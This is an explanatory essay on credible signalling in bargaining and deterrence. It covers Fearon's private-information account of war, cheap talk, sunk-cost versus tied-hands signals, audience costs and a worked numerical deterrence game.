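# Tying Hands and Sinking Costs: Credible Signals Between Bargaining Agents

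## Private information, resolve and why words alone are not believed

In game theory, a signal is an action from which an observer can infer something that only the sender knows. Signals are important in disputes where one party holds something another wants and a fight would hurt both. Each party would like to know how far the other will go before it gives way. Political scientists call this *resolve*, meaning how much a party values what is in dispute, and so whether it would fight rather than yield. A party wants its opponent to believe its resolve is high whether or not it is, so the opponent has reason to doubt a threat.

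The theory developed in the study of war and deterrence, but the same structure appears when two litigants decide whether to settle or go to trial, and it could appear between computer programs that bargain for their owners. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a threat believable when words alone cannot. The leader can *sink costs*, for instance by paying for a troop mobilisation before the other side decides what to do, or *tie hands*, by creating a penalty that the leader will suffer only if they make the threat and then back down.

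### Why a costly fight leaves room for a deal

Two sides that go to war could have agreed beforehand on whatever division of land or money the war produces, and saved the cost of fighting. So the fact that both wanted the same thing is not enough to explain the war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops rational leaders from reaching such an agreement, and sets out the puzzle with a small example.

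Two people can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100, so it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to either of them. Neither should accept less than $30, but both are better off agreeing to any split that gives each of them more than $30.

In general, let the disputed good have size 1, let A win a war with probability *p*, and let war cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, in the same units. A expects *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from war and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. A peaceful division that gives A the share *x* is better for both than war when *x* lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This interval, the *bargaining range*, has width *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything, and a more destructive war makes it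 wider.

Fearon makes three assumptions. The parties accept that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. They do not enjoy gambling over the stakes. They can also divide the good finely enough to reach a settlement inside the range. The third assumption is the easiest to attack, because some goods, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon replies that the parties can usually add money, link the dispute to another issue or draw lots, and he mentions Mafia families that apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery instead of fighting over them. He grants that governments often find such arrangements politically impossible, but attributes this more to domestic politics than to the nature of the good.

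### What keeps the parties from finding it

The parties can miss the bargaining range when one of them knows something that the other does not. Military strength is one example. If each of the two people in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split could satisfy both. Fearon argues that two fully rational parties with the same information would arrive at the same estimate, so a disagreement of this kind has to come from private information. (Analysts with identical facts may still disagree because war is complicated. Fearon finds that entirely plausible, but classes it as a limit on rationality.)

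Resolve is the other example, and here the parties may fight even though they agree on the odds of winning. Keep the $100, the even odds and A's cost of $20. Now suppose that B's cost of fighting is either $5 or $40, that A thinks the two equally likely, and that A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If B's cost is $5, war is worth $45 to B, and B will concede at most $55. If B's cost is $40, war is worth only $10 to B, and B will concede as much as $90. If A demands $55, B will certainly accept. If A demands $90, B will accept half the time and fight otherwise, so A gets 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = $60 on average. A does better with the larger demand, and so accepts an even chance of a war that it would have avoided if it had known B's costs. Fearon proves more generally that, under broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war if A's own costs of war are not too large.

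A cannot learn how tough B is just by asking. If B would lose $40 in a war, it keeps $10 by telling the truth and $45 if A takes it for the tougher kind. B therefore has an incentive to claim to be tough, and A knows this. Fearon's explanation for war combines lack of information with this *incentive to misrepresent*, which prevents the parties from resolving the lack of information by talking.

Fearon illustrates this with the crisis of July 1914. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and on 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The statement was true but had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." When that ambassador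 reported on 26 July that Britain might join France and Russia, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg worried that Britain and France would back Russia to avoid alienating it, perhaps because they thought German mobilisation was a bluff and meant to bluff in return. Bethmann also hid information. He avoided asking directly what Britain would do because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that this may be why the British foreign secretary saw only late in the crisis that a stronger warning was needed.

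A party may also have true and useful information that it would hurt itself by sharing. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own reformed army. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced how good its troops were, and explaining how it planned to win would have reduced Japan's chances of winning.

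Besides private information, Fearon gives equal weight to commitment problems as an obstacle to a deal. In these, both sides know everything relevant, but one would have a reason to break the agreement later, for instance because its power is growing. Private information does not determine whether a particular dispute ends in war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon's argument, holds that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and likens the onset of an individual war to a coin toss. Likewise, in the $100 example, A makes the same demand in every case, and whether war follows depends on which B it happens to meet.

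### Types, beliefs and three kinds of equilibrium

Game theorists describe private information with *types*. A party's type is the private fact about it that the other side is trying to infer. In the example, B has two types, one for each cost of war. The observer begins with a *prior*, the probability it gives to each type before seeing anything, and revises it by Bayes' rule after seeing what the sender does.

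How much an observer should revise their belief about a defender's resolve depends on how often each type would take the action. Suppose half of all defenders have high resolve and always mobilise, while the other half have low resolve and mobilise a quarter of the time. Out of eight defenders, five would then mobilise, and four of those five would have high resolve. An observer who sees a mobilisation should therefore put the probability of high resolve at 4/5. If defenders with low resolve also always mobilised, the observer would learn nothing from a mobilisation, and the probability would stay at 1/2.

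An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by acting differently and the beliefs fit the strategies. In signalling games, as the teaching site Game Theory 101 explains, equilibria fall into three classes:

- In a *separating* equilibrium each type takes a different action, so the action reveals the type.
- In a *pooling* equilibrium all types take the same action, and the observer is left with the prior.
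- In a *semi-separating* equilibrium the types act alike some of the time, as in the mobilisation example. The observer learns something but can still be wrong. A type that mixes between two actions must expect the same payoff from both, or it would drop the worse one.

### A deterrence game in numbers

Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, analyse a game small enough to work through by hand. A *defender* holds a good that a *challenger* wants. The defender learns how much the good is worth to it and may send a signal. The challenger, which knows its own value for the good but not the defender's, sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it does not attack, the defender keeps the good. If it attacks, the defender either yields the good or fights a war, and the winner of the war gets the good.

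The numbers come from one of the illustrations that Sawada and colleagues give. The good is worth 3 to a defender of the high type and 0.8 to one of the low type. The defender wins a war with probability 0.6. War costs the defender 1.5 and the challenger 0.4. The good's value to the challenger, *v*, can be anything from 0 to 2.5 with equal likelihood. Sawada and colleagues let the prior vary; here it is one half, so that the challenger starts out thinking the two types equally likely. Without any signal, the payoffs are these:

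| Outcome | High type | Low type | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Attack, defender yields | 0 | 0 | *v* |
| Attack, defender fights | 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02 | 0.4*v* − 0.4 |

After an attack, the high type fights, because it gets 0.3 from fighting and nothing from yielding. The low type yields, because it would lose 1.02 by fighting. Even the high type would much rather keep the whole 3 without a fight.

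The challenger has to weigh an easy gain against the risk of a war. Let *μ* be its belief that it faces the high type. An attack brings it *v* if the defender is low and 0.4*v* − 0.4 if the defender is high, which averages to (1 − 0.6*μ*)*v* − 0.4*μ*. This is better than staying out, which brings 0, when

*v* > 0.4*μ* / (1 − 0.6*μ*).

With no signal, *μ* stays at one half and the threshold is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286. The challenger values the good more than that, and so attacks, with probability 0.886. Half of the attacks meet a high type, which fights, so the probability of war is 0.443.

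If the challenger could instead see the defender's type, it would attack a low type whatever its own value, and the defender would yield. Against a high type, the challenger's threshold for attacking would rise to 0.4/0.4 = 1, so the probability of an attack would fall to 0.6. War would then occur with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

| | Challenger knows only the prior | Challenger knows the type |
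|---|---|---|
| Probability that a high type faces an attack | 0.886 | 0.600 |
| Probability that a low type faces an attack | 0.886 | 1 |
| Probability of war | 0.443 | 0.300 |
| High type's expected payoff | 0.609 | 1.380 |
| Low type's expected payoff | 0.091 | 0 |
| Challenger's expected payoff | 0.686 | 0.715 |

Private information raises the probability of war in this game by about 0.14. The increase comes entirely from challengers that value the good at between 0.286 and 1 and happen to meet a high type. They attack hoping to meet a low type, and would not have attacked had they known the defender's type. When the challenger knows the type, the challenger and the high type gain, but the low type loses because only the challenger's uncertainty ever protected it. Averaged over the two types, the defender's payoff still rises from 0.35 to 0.69.

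The remaining 0.30 is war that an agreement could prevent, and it arises because the players cannot make offers. A challenger that values the good at 2 expects 0.4 from war against a high-type defender, which expects 0.3. If the defender could keep the good and pay the challenger 1, the challenger would have 1 and the defender 2, so both would prefer the deal to war. Such deals make up Fearon's bargaining range, which the game leaves out to isolate the effect of signals.

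### What "I will fight" is worth

Suppose the defender can now speak before the challenger decides. *Cheap talk* is a message that binds nobody, cannot be checked and does not itself reduce the sender's payoff. If the challenger believed every defender that said "I will fight" and took every other defender for a low type, a high type would say it, since that would raise its expected payoff from 0.3 to 1.38. A low type would say it too, because the claim would deter 40 per cent of challengers and give it an expected payoff of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, whereas admitting that it meant to yield would bring a certain attack and a payoff of zero. Since both types make the statement, it carries no information. The challenger should therefore keep its prior of one half, and the probability of war is again 0.443.

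Choosing different words does not help. If two messages led to different probabilities of attack, both types of defender would send the one with the lower probability, because both would rather keep the good than face an attack. So every message that a defender actually sends must lead to the same probability of attack. In this game, that probability falls steadily as the challenger's belief that the defender is a high type rises, so every message sent must also leave the challenger with the same belief, which must be the prior.

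Fearon proves a similar result for the bargaining game in which B can make an announcement before A makes a demand. As long as A does not choose at random among demands, it demands the same amount after any announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. He suspects the result also holds without that restriction but has not proved it. He notes that an announcement may still shift A's beliefs, but not enough to change its demand.

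These results depend on a sharp conflict of interest, and talk can matter in other settings. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) traces the general point to a model by the economists Crawford and Sobel, which showed that cheap talk can be more precise when the interests of the speaker and the listener are closer. Two drivers who want to avoid a collision can believe each other about which way they will turn. In some bargaining models, a party can also use cheap talk to show that it is willing to negotiate seriously. The same parties may also meet often enough in similar disputes that they want to protect their reputations. A lie would then hurt the liar later, so the talk is no longer quite cheap. The deterrence game has none of these features. Its players meet once, and every defender wants the challenger to stay away.

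### Informing the challenger and changing the defender

According to Fearon, a signal of resolve is informative only if it carries a cost that might deter a less resolved party from sending it. His examples, which do not all work in the same way, are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and creating domestic political costs for a leader whose announcement proves false.

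The challenger cares about the chance that an attack will meet resistance, which in the game so far is the chance that the defender is of the high type. A signal can raise this chance by *informing* the challenger. The high type still fights and the low type still yields, but the challenger has a better idea of which one it faces. A signal can also raise it by *changing what the defender will do*, so that even a defender that values the good at only 0.8 would fight. The challenger then has reason to be careful without learning anything about the defender's type. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, observes that scholars of international relations often confused commitment with signalling until Fearon's 1997 article separated them.

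Revealing resolve and creating it can deter the same challengers but lead to different outcomes if an attack comes anyway. A low type that has merely failed to convince the challenger can yield without a war, but one that has changed its own incentives will fight a war it would otherwise have avoided. Money the defender has already spent does not affect its later choice between fighting and yielding, so in this game sunk costs can work only by informing the challenger. A penalty for backing down does affect that choice, and Sawada and colleagues show that it can either reveal resolve or create it.

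## Sinking costs: paying before the other side decides

A *sunk-cost signal* is an action whose cost the sender bears when it acts, whatever the other side does next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, quotes the definition from Fearon's 1997 article, under which the action must cost the state something to take and must "not affect the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing in a challenge." Sending such a signal is also called *burning money*, and the purest example would be setting fire to banknotes in front of the challenger.

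In the deterrence game, a defender that pays *s* before the challenger moves has *s* less in every outcome:

| Outcome | High type | Low type |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3 − *s* | 0.8 − *s* |
| Attack, defender yields | −*s* | −*s* |
| Attack, defender fights | 0.3 − *s* | −1.02 − *s* |

After the payment, the high type is still 0.3 better off fighting than yielding, and the low type is still 1.02 worse off fighting. The payment can therefore deter a challenger only by providing evidence of the defender's type, which it does only if the low type is less willing to pay.

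### Spence's job market

Quek traces Fearon's two mechanisms to the economist Michael Spence, who studied how employers judge applicants whose ability they cannot see. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) gives an example with two groups of workers. Each worker in the first group produces 1 for the employer, and each in the second produces 2. Workers in either group can buy education, which in this example makes nobody more productive. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive worker *y* in money and effort, but a more productive worker only *y*/2.

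Suppose the employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Workers will buy either exactly *y*\* or nothing, since any other amount costs more without raising the wage. The less productive worker compares 2 − *y*\* with 1, and buys nothing if *y*\* is more than 1. The more productive worker compares 2 − *y*\*/2 with 1, and buys the education if *y*\* is less than 2. So any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the workers correctly. When the employer later sees how much its new workers produce, it finds that its belief about education was right, so it has no reason to change its wages.

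This sorting can leave every worker worse off. If three quarters of the workers are more productive and nobody can get an education, the employer pays everyone the average product, 1.75. With an education requirement of 1.2, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones get 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 after subtracting the cost of their education.

Spence calls it a critical assumption that the signal costs less for more productive workers. Both groups face the same wages, so if education also cost them the same, they would choose the same amount and the employer would learn nothing from it. In the deterrence game, the signal costs both types the same, but they gain different amounts from being believed. The types can separate in both models because the type that wants to be recognised will accept a higher cost for recognition than the other type will accept to imitate it.

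### What the defender has to pay

Suppose the challenger believes a defender is the high type if it pays *s* and the low type otherwise. As with cheap talk, being taken for the high type deters 40 per cent of challengers and is worth 0.32 to a low type, which otherwise gets nothing.

A low type therefore has nothing to gain from imitating the high type if

*s* ≥ 0.32.

A high type that pays expects 1.38 − *s*. If it does not pay, the challenger attacks and it gets 0.3 from fighting. It is willing to pay if

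*s* ≤ 1.08.

Any cost from 0.32 to 1.08 therefore separates the types. Being believed prevents 40 per cent of attacks. Each prevented attack saves the high type 2.7, because an attack reduces its payoff from 3 to 0.3, but saves the low type only 0.8. The upper limit is thus 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.08, and the lower limit is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

In a game of this form, the high type always gains more than the low type from preventing an attack. Let the good be worth *H* to the high type and *L* to the low type, let *p* be the defender's chance of winning, and let *c* be its cost of war. Preventing an attack is worth *L* to the low type and *H* − (*pH* − *c*) = (1 − *p*)*H* + *c* to the high type. The low type yields if attacked because its expected winnings from war, *pL*, are less than *c*. Since *H* is greater than *L*, the high type's gain exceeds (1 − *p*)*L* + *pL*, which is *L*. As long as some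 challengers can be deterred, there is a range of sunk costs that only the high type will accept.

We should expect high types to pay the lowest price in that range. Suppose challengers are used to seeing high types pay 0.8, and a defender pays 0.5. A low type could not profit from paying 0.5 even if every challenger then believed it was a high type, whereas a high type would save 0.3. The challenger should conclude that it faces a high type, so high types have no reason to keep paying 0.8. The same argument applies to every price above 0.32. At 0.32, the low type is indifferent between paying and not paying, and Sawada and colleagues assume that it does not pay. Without that assumption, the high type would have to pay slightly more.

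The high type pays 0.32 to signal and expects a payoff of 1.06, compared with 0.609 when nobody can signal. The low type gets nothing, and the probability of war is 0.30, the same as if the challenger could see the defender's type. The high type has to pay only because a low type could otherwise copy its signal. A defender that committed to a signalling rule before learning its type could reveal that type at a lower cost.

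The amount the high type must pay does not depend on how common low types are. If only one defender in ten were low, the high type would still have to pay 0.32 and would still expect 1.06. Without signals, it would expect 1.145, because most challengers that could be deterred would already stay away. As in Spence's market, even the type that the signal identifies can be worse off when signaling is possible.

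An agreement among defenders to spend nothing would break down. Suppose nobody is paying and one defender pays 0.1. At best, this lowers the probability of attack from 0.687 to 0.6, which is worth about 0.07 to a low type and 0.23 to a high type. Only a high type could profit from paying, so the challenger should infer that the defender is one. Once some high types pay, challengers consider defenders that don't pay more likely to be low types. This gives low types more reason to pay, so the payment has to rise until they no longer gain from making it. Sawada and colleagues use a formal version of this reasoning, the *D1 criterion*, to rule out equilibria in which low types also pay. Roughly, under this criterion the challenger attributes an unexpected action to the type that would profit from it under the wider range of responses.

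No defender bluffs in the separating equilibrium, since every defender that sinks the cost will fight if attacked. Fearon finds the same in his own model, where leaders never sink costs and then fail to respond to a challenge. He treats this as a puzzle, because the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in all real cases.

### Resolved parties with less reason to pay

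Some parties are ready to fight because they would lose little by it, and they may care less about preventing a war. The political scientist Noam Reich builds on this point in *Dynamic Screening*, which rejects the view that resolved states incur costs to prove their resolve. In his model, two states in a crisis can start a war, concede or wait at any moment, and waiting carries a small continuous cost. A state with a high payoff from fighting soon attacks. A state with a very low payoff concedes early, because waiting risks an attack by its rival. Moderately resolved states wait longest, so a state that keeps bearing the cost of waiting reveals that it does not find war very attractive.

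A small change to the deterrence game shows why the two theories differ. Suppose every defender values the good at 3, and the types differ only in their cost of war, which is 0.3 for a tough defender and 2.5 for a weak one. The tough defender expects 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 from fighting, so it gains 1.5 whenever it prevents an attack. The weak defender would yield, so it gains the whole 3. The weak defender would therefore sink any cost that the tough one would, and no sunk cost can separate them unless, as with education in Spence's model, the signal costs the tough one less.

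The case for sunk-cost signals therefore depends on why defenders are resolved. If resolved defenders fight because they value the good more, they also lose more when attacked, so they will spend more to prevent an attack. If they fight because war harms them less, they may spend less. A challenger that does not know which reason applies cannot safely infer resolve from spending alone.

### Costs that are hard to classify

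Mobilising troops, the usual example of a sunk cost, is a mixed signal because troops also help to win wars. Suppose spending on troops raises the defender's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7. The high type's payoff from fighting rises from 0.3 to 0.6, before subtracting what the troops cost, while its payoff from yielding stays at zero. The spending changes the relative value of fighting and yielding, so it does not meet Fearon's definition of a sunk cost. It also deters some challengers that learn nothing from it, because it makes war less attractive to them. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation on mobilisation, treats this kind of spending as a hedge that keeps some of its value if deterrence fails.

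Fearon thought that there were few pure examples, and later work suggests that there may be hardly any. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, Altman and Quek (2024) collected the examples that international relations scholars had given and found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that a state can usually find a better use for the money than burning it, such as improving its chances of victory or paying some of the costs of a war in advance. Paying in advance also fails the definition, because it makes fighting more attractive relative to yielding. If a defender spends 0.2 on moving supplies that it would otherwise have to move during a war, its remaining cost of war falls from 1.5 to 1.3. The evidence comes from cases that scholars chose as illustrations, a limited sample of what states do. But pure signals should be easiest to find among such cases, and their rarity there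 suggests that the model describes one element of real spending but few whole actions.

Spending that the sender wanted anyway can satisfy the definition and still reveal little. Suppose a military exercise costs 0.32 but gives either type 0.2 worth of ceremony and national prestige. Its net cost is only 0.12, and a low type would pay that to gain 0.32. To separate the types, the exercise would have to cost at least 0.52. Spence makes the same correction for education, where the employer's wages are only part of the return because people may also enjoy education or want it for its status. According to Sawada and colleagues, states would spend on preparedness even if they had no information to convey, and may spend more to signal. A challenger can recognise the extra spending only if it has some idea of what the defender would have spent otherwise. The problem is smaller if only the high type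 values the exercise for its own sake. The low type then faces the full cost of 0.32, while the high type can separate itself at a lower net cost.

Rich senders create a similar difficulty, because a payment's value as a signal depends on how much the sender minds making it. Suppose losing a given sum hurts rich defenders only a quarter as much as poor ones. A payment of 0.32 then feels like 0.08 to a rich low type, which would gladly make it. If the challenger can see who is rich, it can expect rich defenders to pay four times as much. If it cannot, only a payment of 1.28 would rule out every low type. A poor high type would pay at most 1.08, so it could not prove its resolve by paying.

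A cost reveals nothing about the sender if someone else pays it. If an ally covers the whole bill for an exercise, both types of defender will hold it. If the ally covers 0.2, the exercise again has to cost 0.52 to deter low types. The ally's spending may be evidence about the ally. Similarly, a base that a previous government paid for is evidence of how much that government valued the territory, and its successor may value it less.

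### Why a past cost can still inform

A common rule of rational choice seems to count against sunk-cost signals. Money already spent is gone whichever option a person chooses next, so it should not influence the choice. The economists Baliga and Ely endorse this rule for rational agents who can process information without limit, although they note that real people often break it. If paying 0.32 makes the defender no more willing to fight, it is hard to see why the challenger should care about the payment.

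The rule is correct, and it holds in the deterrence game. A high type that has paid 0.32 and then comes under attack gets −0.02 from fighting and −0.32 from yielding. It fights because fighting is 0.3 better, just as it would have without paying. But the payment can still inform the challenger, which does not know the defender's type and can reason that a low type would have had nothing to gain by paying. The payment is therefore evidence that the defender was already willing to fight. Real observers may not draw this inference as readily as the theory assumes. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, found that receivers did not give way as senders expected.

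A past cost can even inform the person who paid it. *Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device* models an individual as a series of selves who have different information and tend to put off effort. The present self may pay for something to show a later self that the project is likely to succeed, which encourages the later self to keep working. Someone who seems to be honouring a sunk cost may therefore be responding sensibly to what the cost reveals.

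A defender that did commit the sunk-cost fallacy could deter an attack differently. If having spent the money made yielding feel more than 1.02 worse to a low type, it would fight if attacked, so the challenger would have reason to stay away even without learning anything about the defender's type. The spending would then no longer be a sunk-cost signal in Fearon's sense, because it would have changed the relative value of fighting and yielding.

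## Tying hands: making it costly to back down

The alternative to sinking costs is a *tied-hands signal*, also called *burning bridges*. Under Fearon's 1997 definition, which Quek quotes, such a signal costs the sender nothing if no challenge comes, but makes it more expensive to give way if one does.

Let *k* be the penalty for backing down. In the deterrence game, a defender that has tied its hands has these payoffs:

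| Outcome | High type | Low type |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3 | 0.8 |
| Attack, defender yields | −*k* | −*k* |
| Attack, defender fights | 0.3 | −1.02 |

This penalty reduces the payoff only where the defender yields, whereas a sunk cost reduces it in every row. The high type fights anyway, so it never incurs the penalty. The penalty can give the low type a reason not to make the threat or, once it has made the threat, a reason to fight.

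### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling had explained the logic of such penalties four decades earlier in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), which argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some freedom to choose. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. If the buyer just insists on paying no more than $16,000, the seller can hold out for $19,000, because the buyer would still gain $1,000 by agreeing. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would then leave him $4,000 worse off than walking away. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, she should accept that price.

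The bet works only because it changes what the buyer will do and the seller can see that it does. It gives the seller no new information about what the house is worth to the buyer.

Schelling also noticed that the seller could get around the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would collect nothing. The buyer can make this harder by betting with many people, since the seller would have to negotiate with all of them. A national electorate is difficult to buy off for the same reason.

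In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that he hit on the idea in graduate school and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Several of his examples involve an audience. Union officials may convince their members that the employer can afford a wage of $2, so that the officials would lose their positions if they accepted $1.60. Governments may stir up public opinion before a negotiation so that they cannot make concessions.

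### The audience-cost argument

Political scientists call the penalty that such observers impose an *audience cost*. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) built a model of crises around it. At each moment, two leaders choose whether to attack, back down or escalate, and a leader who backs down incurs an audience cost that grows as the public confrontation continues. This growing cost allows each leader to learn whether the other would prefer war to a settlement. In the model, publicly known differences in military strength do not directly affect who backs down once a crisis has begun. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, so Fearon expected that democracies could signal more credibly than other states.

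For a public threat to tie a leader's hands in a way that deters an adversary, five things have to be true:

1. The leader makes the threat where an audience can hear it.
2. The audience can see whether the leader backs down.
3. The audience will punish a leader who backs down more than one who gave way without making a threat.
4. The leader foresees this punishment.
5. The adversary knows that the leader faces it.

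If either the threat or the retreat is secret, the audience has nothing to punish. Schelling noted that a party with no public of its own may therefore try to keep the other side's public out of the negotiations. Senior officials can also be the audience. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, points out that in a dictatorship they will usually know that their leader made a threat and retreated, even without a free press.

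A threat ties a leader's hands only if voters punish yielding more after a threat than they would have without one. If voters punished the loss of a territory by 0.5 whether or not the leader had promised to defend it, making a threat would not add to the penalty for yielding.

Weeks gives two reasons why an audience might impose this extra punishment. First, a failed bluff damages the country's credibility, which a new leader might restore, so even people who favoured the retreat may have a reason to remove the current leader. Second, the failed bluff may suggest that the leader is incompetent. But people relieved to have avoided a war might not act on either reason, so experiments are needed to test whether audiences do punish leaders for backing down.

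An audience must be able to punish a leader as well as want to. Weeks compares removing a leader to a *stag hunt*, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if enough of them take part. People who move against a leader without enough support risk prison or worse, so they need to know what others intend. In democracies, free speech and elections solve this problem. Officials in some autocracies can solve it too, if the leader controls neither the secret police nor the officials' careers. The Soviet officials who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the cooperation of the KGB and majorities in the party's leading bodies, and nearly all top officials kept their posts afterwards. A dictator who personally controls the police and all appointments faces no group that can coordinate against him, so he cannot tie his hands this way.

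The leader has to foresee the punishment, because an unexpected penalty cannot discourage a bluff. A leader with little resolve who underestimates the public's anger may make a threat lightly, then find when challenged that backing down would be worse than fighting.

If the adversary does not know about the penalty, the leader takes on a risk without deterring anyone. In the deterrence game, a low type that secretly bound itself to fight would still face an attack with probability 0.886. Its expected payoff would be −0.81, compared with 0.09 if it had not bound itself. According to Weeks, the adversary only needs to know that some group could punish the leader, and does not have to follow opinion polls. But this can be hard to judge in a new democracy or an unstable regime, where nobody yet knows whether the official rules will hold.

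Her statistical analysis of military disputes does not support Fearon's expectation that democracies are generally better at signalling resolve. They were no better at it than most autocracies, and had an advantage only over personal dictatorships, some monarchies and regimes too new or unstable for outsiders to read.

### The penalty that stops a bluff

Suppose the challenger believes that a defender is the high type if it accepts the penalty *k* and the low type otherwise. As with sunk costs, being taken for the high type reduces the probability of an attack from 1 to 0.6. A low type that plans to bluff keeps the good with probability 0.4 and pays the penalty with probability 0.6. It expects

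0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6*k* = 0.32 − 0.6*k*,

compared with nothing if it stays silent. Bluffing therefore does not pay if

*k* ≥ 0.32 / 0.6 ≈ 0.533.

This penalty is higher than the sunk cost of 0.32 that separates the types, because a bluffer incurs it only if someone attacks. A sunk cost of 0.4 would therefore be enough, but a penalty of 0.4 for backing down would not. If voters punished only half of the leaders who backed down, the penalty would have to be at least 1.07 for a low type to expect a penalty of 0.533 from backing down.

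The high type will accept any penalty for backing down, because it never backs down. But even the high type would refuse a sunk cost above 1.08.

### Informing or locking in

So far the penalty has worked by informing the challenger. It can also produce *lock-in*, by making a low type fight once it has made the threat. This requires a penalty of at least 1.02, the amount a low type expects to lose by fighting. At exactly 1.02, a low type is indifferent between fighting and yielding, and Sawada and colleagues assume it fights.

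No low type would choose to lock itself in here. It would keep the good with probability 0.4 and fight with probability 0.6, for an expected payoff of

0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 1.02 = −0.292.

A low type does better to stay silent, yield if attacked and get nothing. The types therefore separate at any penalty of 0.533 or more. A penalty of 6 works no better than one of 1.02, because a low type would rather fight than incur it.

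The result changes if the challenger values the good less. In another illustration by Sawada and colleagues, the challenger's value can be anything from 0 to 1.5, with equal likelihood. A challenger that expects a fight still attacks only if it values the good at more than 1, but now only a third of challengers do. A believable threat is more effective, and so more tempting to a low type. To make bluffing unprofitable, the penalty would have to satisfy

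(2/3) × 0.8 − (1/3)*k* ≤ 0, or *k* ≥ 1.6.

But a low type that faced a penalty of 1.6 would not back down. It would fight and lose 1.02 instead. Making the threat would then bring it

(2/3) × 0.8 − (1/3) × 1.02 = 0.193,

which is better than staying silent. If a large enough penalty is available, the low type makes the threat and carries it out if attacked.

| | Challenger's value from 0 to 2.5 | Challenger's value from 0 to 1.5 |
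|---|---|---|
| Share of challengers that a believable threat deters | 0.4 | 0.667 |
| Penalty at which bluffing stops paying, if the low type would yield | 0.533 | 1.6 |
| Penalty at which the low type would fight | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Low type's expected payoff if locked in | −0.292 | 0.193 |
| Who makes the threat | High type only | Both types |

With these payoffs, the low type prefers lock-in to silence once a believable threat deters more than about 56 per cent of challengers.

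When both types commit themselves to fighting, the challenger does not need to know which one it faces. Suppose low types accept a penalty of 1.1 for backing down and high types accept a penalty of 2. The challenger can tell them apart, but it attacks both equally often because both will fight. The low type will fight even though it still values the good at only 0.8 and still expects to lose 1.02 in a war.

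### When the penalty is too small

A defender may not be able to create a penalty large enough for either effect. In the original game, the challenger's value runs up to 2.5 and half of all defenders are low types. Sawada and colleagues show that if the largest possible penalty in this game is 0.2, high types will accept that penalty and some low types will copy them.

In equilibrium, out of ten defenders, all five high types make the threat and two of the five low types bluff, so a challenger that sees a threat puts the probability of a high type at 5/7. It then attacks if it values the good at more than 0.5, which happens 80 per cent of the time. A bluffing low type keeps 0.8 with probability 0.2 and loses 0.2 with probability 0.8. The expected gain equals the expected loss, so the low type is indifferent between bluffing and staying silent. If the largest possible penalty is about 0.10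 or less, every low type bluffs, and the challenger learns nothing from the threat.

A penalty that works against one challenger may fail against another. A penalty of 0.6 separates the types when the challenger's value can be as high as 2.5, but when that value can be no higher than 1.5, two out of nine low types would still bluff.

Fearon's finding that leaders never bluff applies to both tied hands and sunk costs. With tied hands, it holds in the deterrence game as long as the defender can create a large enough penalty for backing down. Limits on audience costs may therefore help explain why leaders seem to bluff in some real cases.

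### Private threats, promises and treaties

A threat that only the challenger hears creates no audience cost, so in the deterrence game it is cheap talk. But if the two parties will meet again, the challenger can act as the audience. Schelling describes a bargainer who argues that giving way now would lead the other side to expect concessions in later negotiations.

The audience for a promise to defend an ally includes the ally and any other states that rely on similar promises. Schelling suggested that defence treaties between strong and weak states might best be seen as a way for the strong state to surrender "an embarrassing freedom of choice." But Martin cites a finding by Leeds that alliance members break their wartime commitments about 25 per cent of the time. The penalty was evidently too small to deter the members that broke their promises. It is harder to tell how much it influenced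 the members that kept their promises, since some of them would have fought without a treaty.

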